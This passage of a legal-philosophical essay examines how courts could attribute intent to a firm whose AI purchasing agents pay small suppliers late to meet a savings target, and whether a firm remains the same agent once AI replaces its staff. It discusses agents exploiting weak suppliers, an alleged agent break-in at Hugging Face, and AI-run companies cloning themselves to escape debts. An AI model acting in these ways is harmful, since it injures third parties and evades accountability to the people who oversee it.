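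Diamantis notes that few courts have taken up the doctrine outside the First Circuit, the New England region where the Bank of New England case arose. The doctrine also combines only facts, not purposes, so one person's wish to save money and another's power to schedule payments don't add up to a plan to profit from late payment. In the Bank of New England case, the prosecution also had to prove that the bank had acted wilfully, and for that the court looked to deliberate failures by employees or the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. A manufacturer that let software control payment dates and never checked them might be flagrantly indifferent, but it could be indifferent to its suppliers without wanting to profit from them.

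The table shows what each rule would attribute to the manufacturer at three stages. In the last stage, the head leaves the schedule unchanged because the 8% target depends on it.

| Rule | No person has noticed | Only the accounts clerk has noticed | The head of purchasing knows and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | Neither | Neither | Probably neither |
| *Meridian* | Neither | Knowledge, if the statute covers the clerk's post | Knowledge and intent, if it covers the head's post |
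| Senior-manager rule | Neither | Neither | Knowledge and intent, if purchasing is a substantial part of the business |
| Respondeat superior | Neither | Knowledge | Knowledge and intent |
| Collective knowledge | Knowledge, if employees hold all the pieces | Knowledge | Knowledge and intent |

The agents had sorted suppliers by their ability to retaliate and paid the weak ones late. If a human buyer had done that, American law would have attributed the buyer's purpose to the firm, even if nobody else ever heard of it. Because software had replaced the buyer, there was no human purpose to attribute. The firm therefore had no intent to profit under any of the rules until somebody noticed what the agents were doing.

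### The extended corporate mind

Diamantis has tried in several articles to close this gap. He argues in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that looking for a guilty programmer will seldom be enough. Some programmers design software to break the law, and respondeat superior then applies in the usual way. Others are careless, which is enough for offences that require only negligence or recklessness. But many of the most important corporate offences require purpose or knowledge, and self-learning software can cause harm even when everyone who built it is innocent.

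His first fix borrows philosophy's extended mind thesis, that a person's mind includes outside aids that do enough of the remembering or deciding. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies the thesis to companies that use algorithms to fill employees' roles. A court should attribute to such a company the same mental states it would if employees had followed the same pattern of behaviour. In the manufacturer's case, the court would imagine ten human buyers who kept paying small suppliers 60 days late and large ones on time. It would probably infer that they did it for the money and so convict the firm of both offences.

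The comparison can go wrong because different causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose small suppliers use an old invoice form, and the software misreads the date on it. The firm would again pay small suppliers late and large ones on time, but by mistake. A lawyer could ask human buyers what they thought they were doing, but with AI agents the court would need their logs, or a test of whether correcting the form ended the delay. Diamantis's rule is fairest if it lets the company bring such evidence.

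If the law treated everything on a company's servers as part of the corporate mind, the company would count as knowing the contents of emails that nobody has opened in ten years. This is the legal version of the problem of cognitive bloat. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that auditors could record and courts could use. Such measures might separate information that a firm's systems can readily find and use from information that is only archived. They would help less with purpose, because a firm's ability to look up a due date isn't evidence that it wanted to miss it.

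### Algorithms as employees

Liability usually requires an act as well as a state of mind, and attributing the act can be just as hard. In 2015, an assembly robot at an American car plant killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies but, as Diamantis recounts, couldn't directly claim that one of them had killed her. He had to look for earlier carelessness that had led to her death. Late payment is easier to attribute, because a firm fails to pay whenever the money doesn't arrive, whoever or whatever caused the delay.

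In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The existing rules about employees would then apply to any harm it does. The purchasing agents seem to qualify, because the manufacturer sets their target, can change their permissions or switch them off, and keeps the interest they save.

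The company that trained the underlying model also has some control and earns fees. Diamantis accepts that several companies may control and profit from the same algorithm in different ways, that disputes about this would be expensive, and that "substantial" is vague. He defends the vagueness by arguing that companies would structure their contracts to avoid a precise threshold.

An alternative is strict liability, which would make a company pay for any harm its algorithms cause, even if it was not at fault. Diamantis fears that this would discourage innovation, and adds that a court would still have to decide whose algorithm it was. His second objection is fair for software that several companies build and run together, but less so for the manufacturer, whose contract with the gasket maker already determines who owes her the money.

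The employee model makes the firm liable, but it needs the earlier proposal to supply the intent. Respondeat superior attributes a human employee's intent and knowledge to the employer. If the law doesn't specify what an employed algorithm intends, there is no intent to attribute. Diamantis's own *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) lists what a rule holding one party liable for another's algorithm should achieve, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most available models fall short.

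He also warns that current law encourages companies to automate too early, because software exposes them to less liability than employees do. This follows from the incentives, but it is hard to know how much liability affects real decisions, since a manufacturer that would save ten buyers' wages already has enough reason to automate.

### Reading intent from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company's states of mind exist in the systems of conduct, policies and practices that it adopts and uses. Under her model, which she calls systems intentionality, a court works out what the company knew and intended by interpreting those systems, without having to find a person who had the same thoughts. The model has much in common with French's internal decision structures, but Bant gives more weight to what a company does than to its rules.

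Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains this with the example of a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe evidently intends to bake a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs or a helper folds in the flour while hoping the cake will fail. If the cook calls it a cake recipe but keeps producing pancakes, the natural conclusion is that the cook means to make pancakes. The cook can still prove a mistake, for instance by showing that the food processor broke down, but the excuse gets weaker each time the cook makes pancakes again without changing anything.

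Bant draws several rules from this. A company always intends the conduct that makes up its system, but whether it also intends the results depends on the system's features. The company is also taken to know the critical features, since otherwise the system could work as it should only by luck. The company therefore has to prove a mistake. Omitted steps, default settings and the company's response to harm are also evidence.

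The manufacturer's formal policy may be to pay on the contract date, but the system it runs pays small suppliers 60 days late. The system rewards savings, counts interest as a saving, lets the agents move payment dates and doesn't check whether payments are overdue. If the firm keeps using this system after complaints, Bant's model gives a strong reason to say that the firm intends to pay late. Philosophers who think that firms have intentions of their own could cite the same evidence.

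Her model is less convincing for the first months. The cook must know the steps of the recipe because the cake would otherwise be a coincidence. This inference fails when an AI agent works out the steps itself. The manufacturer's system met the 8% target reliably, although nobody at the firm knew how. Bant writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making", which fits an automated form better than agents that search for new ways to meet a target. The missing check does show that the firm cared more about savings than about punctuality. That could be indifference to small suppliers without being an intention to make them wait.

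The outcome also depends heavily on where the court draws the boundaries of the system. A court that looks at the whole purchasing office sees a system for cutting costs, while one that looks only at the payment schedule for small suppliers sees a system for paying them late. Bant says the level of generality should suit the legal question, which still lets the two sides argue for different boundaries.

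### The Australian reception

The High Court of Australia considered the idea in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran a college whose fees the government paid through a student loan scheme. The college removed safeguards from its enrolment process despite the known risk that people would enrol without realizing it or would be unsuited to the course. The regulator won the case. About A$54 million was at stake, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*.

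Justice Gordon adopted Bant's approach, writing that "[s]ystems are inherently purposive". Justice Edelman reached a similar position in separate reasons. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, writes that two more of the seven judges supported Gordon's reasoning, though Bant calls that only arguable. Bant also accepts that the endorsement was partial, because the case concerned unconscionable conduct under a consumer statute.

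Gordon and Edelman differ on a point that could decide the late-payment case. Edelman wrote of systems built with the authority of senior people who control the company, while Gordon accepted that a system can also develop from practice. The manufacturer's directors authorized an office of AI agents but not a practice of paying late. That practice could still be the firm's own system under Gordon's view, once it had become established. Under Edelman's view, a court would have to decide whether the late payments arose out of the system the directors authorized. Bant objects that a narrow reading would let companies plead ignorance of long-standing malpractice because their senior officers had not noticed it.

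Australian courts have started to use the model elsewhere. According to the University of Western Australia's entry on *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), the Supreme Court of Victoria approved it in April 2026 as a way to prove the mental states required for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving the abuse of public power. Cheong argues that English courts are already moving the same way, without saying so, in cases about parent companies' duties to people harmed by their subsidiaries. Those cases concern negligence, so they are better evidence that courts look at systems than that they find intentions in them.

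In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies the model to Robodebt as a thought experiment. She concludes that the scheme suggests a culpable organizational mindset, well beyond the mistakes and ignorance that ministers and officials claimed. On this approach, the disagreement between the two Robodebt inquiries about particular officials would matter less, because a court could interpret the scheme's design, and its continuation after complaints, without settling what Campbell or Morrison knew.

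### What courts have decided about software

Few courts have had to decide what a company knew when its software acted. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a computer program. After a fault in Quoine's system, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, a defence that depended on whether B2C2 knew the other side was mistaken.

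Because B2C2's program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority asked what its programmer had known from the time he wrote it until the trades. He had included the extreme price as a fallback but had not known of any mistake or planned to exploit one, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and such a trader would have seen the error at once.

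The majority's method would work poorly for the purchasing agents because there is no one programmer whose knowledge a court could examine. The agents' choices depend on a model that another company trained, the firm's instructions and whatever the agents have since written in their records. Lord Mance's question would be easier to answer, because any reasonable buyer would know that an invoice 60 days past its due date is late. But his answer describes what an imaginary trader would know, whether or not anyone actually knew it.

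*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) was a claim for negligent misrepresentation, so British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline or its chatbot had meant to mislead Jake Moffatt. After his grandmother died, the chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

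In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley says that employers using screening software supplied by Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. He alleged that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone meant it to. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

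The agent in that case is Workday the company, not its software, so the ruling does not support the idea that software can be an agent in law. It does suggest that a supplier can become liable by taking over a client's decisions, which might one day matter to companies that provide AI purchasing agents.

### Claims still before the courts

A pending suit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows how a claimant can bring claims that require intent alongside claims that do not. Families of deceased patients sued in 2023 over nH Predict, an algorithm they say led the company to refuse care that the patients' doctors had approved. They allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision, as Killoran and Park (2026)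 recount in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claims against UnitedHealth for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The contract claim does not require proof of intent. If the insurer promised that clinicians would decide and an algorithm decided instead, it broke the promise. What UnitedHealth knew about the algorithm's error rate matters more to the bad faith claim. If the company knew the error rate and kept using the algorithm because of it, ordinary rules would be enough to attribute the intent to the company, because people there would have had that intent.

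California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. This claim depends on what OpenAI should have expected, so California doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the attack or that the agents intended it. Proving that OpenAI deliberately attacked Hugging Face would be far harder, since its staff did not know that the attack was happening.

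Liability without intent therefore covers much of the harm that AI agents do. But some rules that look independent of intent still depend on it indirectly. Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud makes a company liable when an employee or other associate commits fraud, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Fraud requires someone to have been dishonest, so if software alone misled the victim, there would probably be no fraud for the company to have prevented.

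### Finding an intention or assigning one

Lawyers sometimes write as if they were discovering a company's real intention, and sometimes as if they were stipulating one. Diamantis openly stipulates one in a passage that Corporate Crime Reporter quotes in *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, where he writes that the law must sometimes treat companies "as if" they know what is on their servers and intend what their automated systems decide. Edelman likewise has the law treat a corporation as though its system were a natural person. Bant makes the stronger claim that a company's system partly constitutes its state of mind.

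Two Canadian cases from 2024 support the view that courts assign intentions to firms. In both, an officer had defrauded people through a company that later became insolvent. Mondaq's *Setting the Precedent* describes how the Supreme Court of Canada found for the creditors each time. In *Aquino v Bondfield Construction* it attributed the officer's dishonest intent to the company, because the law in question was meant to protect creditors. In *Scott v Golden Oaks Enterprises* it declined to attribute the officer's knowledge to the company, because doing so would have put the company's claims past the time limit. Unlike a person's knowledge, a company's knowledge in law can apparently depend on the purpose of the statute.

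Evidence of what people actually knew and intended still matters. In the Canadian cases, someone had to prove that the officers were dishonest, and only attributing that dishonesty to the company was a matter of policy. A trial over the late payments would also bring out emails, payment reports and the agents' logs, which could show that someone had noticed the delay and kept quiet. The less a rule relies on such evidence, the less a verdict under it reveals about whose intention the payments expressed. If the manufacturer lost under Bant's model only because it couldn't prove a mistake, the court would have found an intention that may not have existed.

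The gasket maker can strengthen the evidence before trial by writing to the directors and listing each invoice and its due date. If they discuss the letter and leave the schedule unchanged because of the 8% target, the firm has both knowledge and intent from that day on, even under the rule in *Tesco*.

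## Whether the organization stays the same agent as its people are replaced

When the manufacturer's last human buyer left, the gasket maker no longer knew anyone there, but she still thought of it as the company that had promised to pay her on time. Ordinary staff turnover suggests she was right. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Philip Pettit points out that some groups can stay the same while their members change. A university outlives all its professors, but the passengers on a bus become a different group after every stop. Companies have similar continuity in law. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a limited liability company (LLC) has no end date unless its governing agreement sets one, and an owner's death or resignation doesn't normally dissolve it.

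But the professors' successors are also people. If AI agents replace the organization's people, it is less clear that the organization pursuing the 8% target is still the agent that adopted it.

### Replacing the firm one post at a time

In 1986, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that ends up with no people. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells his story, in which Rupert Personless and his partners found a company and later sell shares to the public. Professional managers take over when the founders retire. Eventually the company buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management over to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that this barely affects the company's legal status, and that it can still enforce its contracts and must still perform them. Reyes notes that some scholars have found the story implausible, but that newer technology allows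 something close to it.

There are four reasons to call a firm the same agent after its people are replaced. The first is legal identity, meaning that it is still the same company in law, with the same debts. The second is continuity of procedures and records, so that new decisions start from existing files. The third is continuity of aims. The fourth is a self-renewing membership, in which members find and train their own successors, as when buyers interview a new colleague and tell her which suppliers to watch. This last reason adapts Lewis-Martin's idea that a group agent consists of processes that keep producing the group.

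The table applies these criteria as the manufacturer replaces more of its people.

| Who has gone | Legal identity | Procedures and records | Aims | Self-renewing membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten buyers | Same | Continue | The 8% target survives; paying small suppliers on time does not | Lost in purchasing only |
| The head of purchasing | Same | Continue | Nobody in the office can say what the plan was for | Lost in purchasing only |
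| All other staff and managers | Same | Continue | Written targets survive; unwritten ones may not | Only on the board |
| The directors | Doubtful | Continue | The last targets stay in force | Lost, unless AI agents count as members |

The company's aims start to change at the first stage, but its legal identity is not in doubt until the last. Records might even improve, since AI agents can log more than people write down. But if the buyers paid small suppliers promptly out of habit and never wrote down why, their successors would not have learned from the files that this mattered.

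The criteria can also conflict in firms without any AI. If a company goes bankrupt and a new one buys its factory, files and brand and rehires its staff, most people would call it the same business, even though its legal identity is new. Most would also say that a dormant company bought just for its registration has become a different business, even though it keeps its legal identity. Legal identity therefore seems a poor guide to whether an agent has survived.

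It is harder to judge whether a staff of AI agents renews itself. The manufacturer made neither its human buyers nor its agents. It chose the buyers and taught them the job, and it can similarly choose a model, write its instructions and pass on the files. But the buyers could train a successor without outside help, while the agents could not produce another model if the only provider withdrew the one they run on.

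### What a firm is made of

On a functional account such as List's, an agent survives as long as its functional organization does, so all the people can leave if whatever replaces them preserves the states that work as the firm's beliefs and goals. A related view identifies a group with its structure of linked posts, which would be too strict if any reorganization ended the group. Lasagni (2024), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, argues that the social factors behind a group's structure also limit how far that structure can change while the group stays the same. The manufacturer could perhaps merge purchasing with accounts and remain the same group, since its owners and the law allow that, but not if it became a different kind of group, such as a choir.

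Constitution accounts start from what a thing is made of. The philosopher Lynne Baker used statues to explain constitution. A block of marble constitutes a statue in the right circumstances, which include a sculptor's intentions and the existence of art. The statue and the block are in the same place but are different things, because the block, unlike the statue, could have existed in a world without art.

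Berrutti Bartesaghi applies Baker's theory to groups in *Constituted Group Agents*, a proposal presented in July 2026. The proposal argues that a group agent must be a material object, not a mind separate from its members, because actions have to start somewhere. But the members can't be its parts, because a part of a part is a part of the whole, so if a buyer were part of the firm, her kidneys would be too. Berrutti Bartesaghi concludes that members constitute the group agent without being parts of it, and that its actions can therefore originate from the group itself. Harris (2019) gives structure a larger role in *How Individuals Constitute Group Agents*, arguing that individuals constitute a group of a certain kind by having the structure characteristic of that kind. Berrutti Bartesaghi objects that this version still relies on parts.

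Both proposals allow a firm to survive human turnover, as a statue can survive repairs. When AI agents replace people, the result depends on whether the agents can be members. If they can, replacing people with agents is like repairing the statue with a new material. If they are only instruments, the firm shrinks with each departure, and a late payment that starts with an agent doesn't originate from the firm.

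A functionalist can object that this makes the firm's survival depend on something that may have no effect on what it does. Suppose a thousand AI agents run the manufacturer and the only person left is a night watchman. If only people can constitute a firm, it still exists because of him and ends when he retires, though its customers would notice nothing. Harris could reply that one watchman doesn't have the structure of a manufacturer. But then the firm must have ended with some earlier departure, and it isn't clear which. Baker herself thought that a person could survive the gradual replacement of an organic body by an artificial one, so her theory gives no obvious reason to require that a firm be made up of people.

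The best objection to functional accounts is that organizations can be copied. The manufacturer could set up a second company overnight with the same AI agents, instructions, files and targets. Both companies would continue the original equally well, but they can't both be the same company as the original. This was hardly a practical problem when the staff were human, because the same ten buyers can't work full-time in two offices. A functionalist could answer that the original is whichever company has the old registration, but then its identity would depend on the law rather than on how the organization functions.

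*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that such companies could clone themselves to avoid accountability. For instance, one copy might keep the customers while the other kept the debts. A constitution account can treat the copy as a second object, like a second cast of a bronze statue. This treatment works less well if both companies rent the same model on the same computers.

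### Resignations and updates

Human buyers come to work with aims the firm didn't give them. One may have a brother who runs a small supplier, and another may belong to a church that condemns late payment. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit lists the members' acquiescence among the things a group agent needs, and says it must be intentional but need not be voluntary. A buyer who needs the salary may go along reluctantly, but she can stop. A board that changes its aims therefore has to persuade people or replace them, which slows the change and gives somebody a chance to object.

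LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, warns that a company controlled by an algorithm "need not recoil" from violence against people. This is too sweeping for current AI agents, since some refused work in Shen and colleagues' experiments. But their refusals come largely from a provider's training rather than from a life outside the firm. An agent also has no salary to give up, and the firm can replace it with a more compliant model the same day.

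Copies of one model are also likely to refuse or comply together. If each of ten buyers independently has a 10% chance of refusing an improper order, the chance that at least one will refuse is about 65%. If ten agents always respond alike, that chance stays at 10%. Real agents fall in between, because they see different files and their answers vary.

AI agents can also change faster than a human staff. If two of the ten buyers leave in a year, the newcomers join eight people who know how the office works, but a model update can replace the judgment of every agent in the firm overnight. If the update shifted the agents' priorities, as further training did in Park's experiment, the purchasing agents could treat small suppliers differently even though their instructions and files stayed the same.

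Human firms can also change suddenly, for example after a takeover, but somebody decides on a takeover and the staff usually hear about it. A model's provider might release an update for reasons unrelated to purchasing, and the head of purchasing might learn of its effects from a supplier. The firm could often postpone the update and test the new model on last month's invoices, but somebody would have to decide which differences mattered.

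AI agents are easy to copy, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that if they could vote, a company could create very large numbers of voters and concentrate power in itself.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that incentives and selection, from both markets and the law, will force AI-run companies, which they call "A-corps", to become persistent entities that have coherent goals and respond rationally to legal liability. If they are right, a firm might have steadier aims after replacing its people than before, though not necessarily the aims those people had. However, a company that can escape its debts by copying itself has less reason to remain a single entity.

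### A company with no members

The replacement of people might extend beyond the board to the owners. Shawn Bayern argues that American law could allow an LLC with no members, as an LLC's owners are called. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes four steps. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. She has it adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, which requires the company to act as a piece of software determines. She transfers the equipment and rights that the software needs to the company, and then she withdraws. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue. The software could be simple. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern 2014) uses the example of a program that runs vending machines and pays people to restock them.

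The main objections are to the founder's withdrawal. Scherer (2018) argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that courts would not let the company continue, since New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition can't override the statute's rules on dissolution, which allow some periods without members. Virginia even lets an LLC start without any. The uniform act that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved LLC continues while it is wound up, which can take years.

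Delaware's statute seems stricter. An agreement there can also replace the 90 days with another period, but dissolution follows unless someone becomes a member within that period.

Bayern has two alternatives in which the companies still have members. In one, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other and withdraws from both. LoPucki considers Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable but accepts that this arrangement could work. In the other, an LLC has 1,000 members scattered around the country, and any change to its agreement needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 members to vote no on everything, so a proposal can get at most 980. The 1,000 members would legally own the company and be nominal participants in everything it did.

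Scherer also thinks the result is absurd. Bayern answers by imagining that a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000 and that the neighbours go to court eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what they could claim, or who should get the house if the court dissolved the company. Bayern adds that the state could still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company from outside. That is a fair reply to the charge of absurdity, but outside regulation gives much weaker direction than a seat on the board, because a regulator can forbid late payment but doesn't normally choose a firm's targets.

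Lawmakers are considering how far AI may replace people in companies. Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could sign contracts, own property and be sued, but only within a supervised trial (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). It would still need one human (Cawley, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, 2026). In October 2026, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still under consideration in November, when Quinn raised questions about its transparency in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

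A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature would stop the replacement of people much earlier, by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, but AI Frontiers points out that these laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation.

### A threshold or a gradual loss

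No single departure seems to turn the manufacturer into a different agent. If it was the same firm with ten buyers, it was the same with nine, and similar reasoning applies down to the last. But this doesn't show that nothing changes overall, since taking away one grain at a time eventually removes a heap. On a functional account, the original agent is probably lost gradually, though a model update could make the loss sudden. A constitution account that admits only people has to set a threshold at which the agent changes, and the watchman's retirement is an unconvincing one.

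Control has a clearer threshold. LoPucki counts an algorithm as controlling a company only when it makes the decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify it. By this definition, the manufacturer remains under some human control as long as one director can change the agents' instructions, even if software fills every other post. In Bayern's example, the company passes the threshold on the day its founder withdraws. Its business could stay the same that day, so it could pass the threshold and still be the same agent.

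Even if the firm remains the same agent as its people are replaced, whose intentions it acts on is still an open question. A person who changes careers at 50 is still the same person, but no longer intends what she intended at 20. If the manufacturer is the same agent that made the promise to the gasket maker, it is breaking its own promise rather than one inherited from a predecessor, but that doesn't show whether the firm itself intends to break it or only its agents do.

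Whether the organization is still the same agent matters more for old intentions. Suppose every director who voted for the 8% target has retired and nobody has reconsidered it since. If the firm itself had the intention and is still the same agent, it can have kept the intention without anyone adopting it again. If the intention belonged to the directors, their successors have to adopt the target before it reflects what they want. New directors who read the target in their board papers and build a budget on it have probably adopted it.

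A company with no members would have no successors to adopt its founder's intentions. If the founder programmed it to buy cheaply and pay late, then withdrew and regretted those instructions ten years later, the company would still be acting on an intention she no longer had. Whether anything still had that intention would depend on whether the company or its software can have intentions at all.
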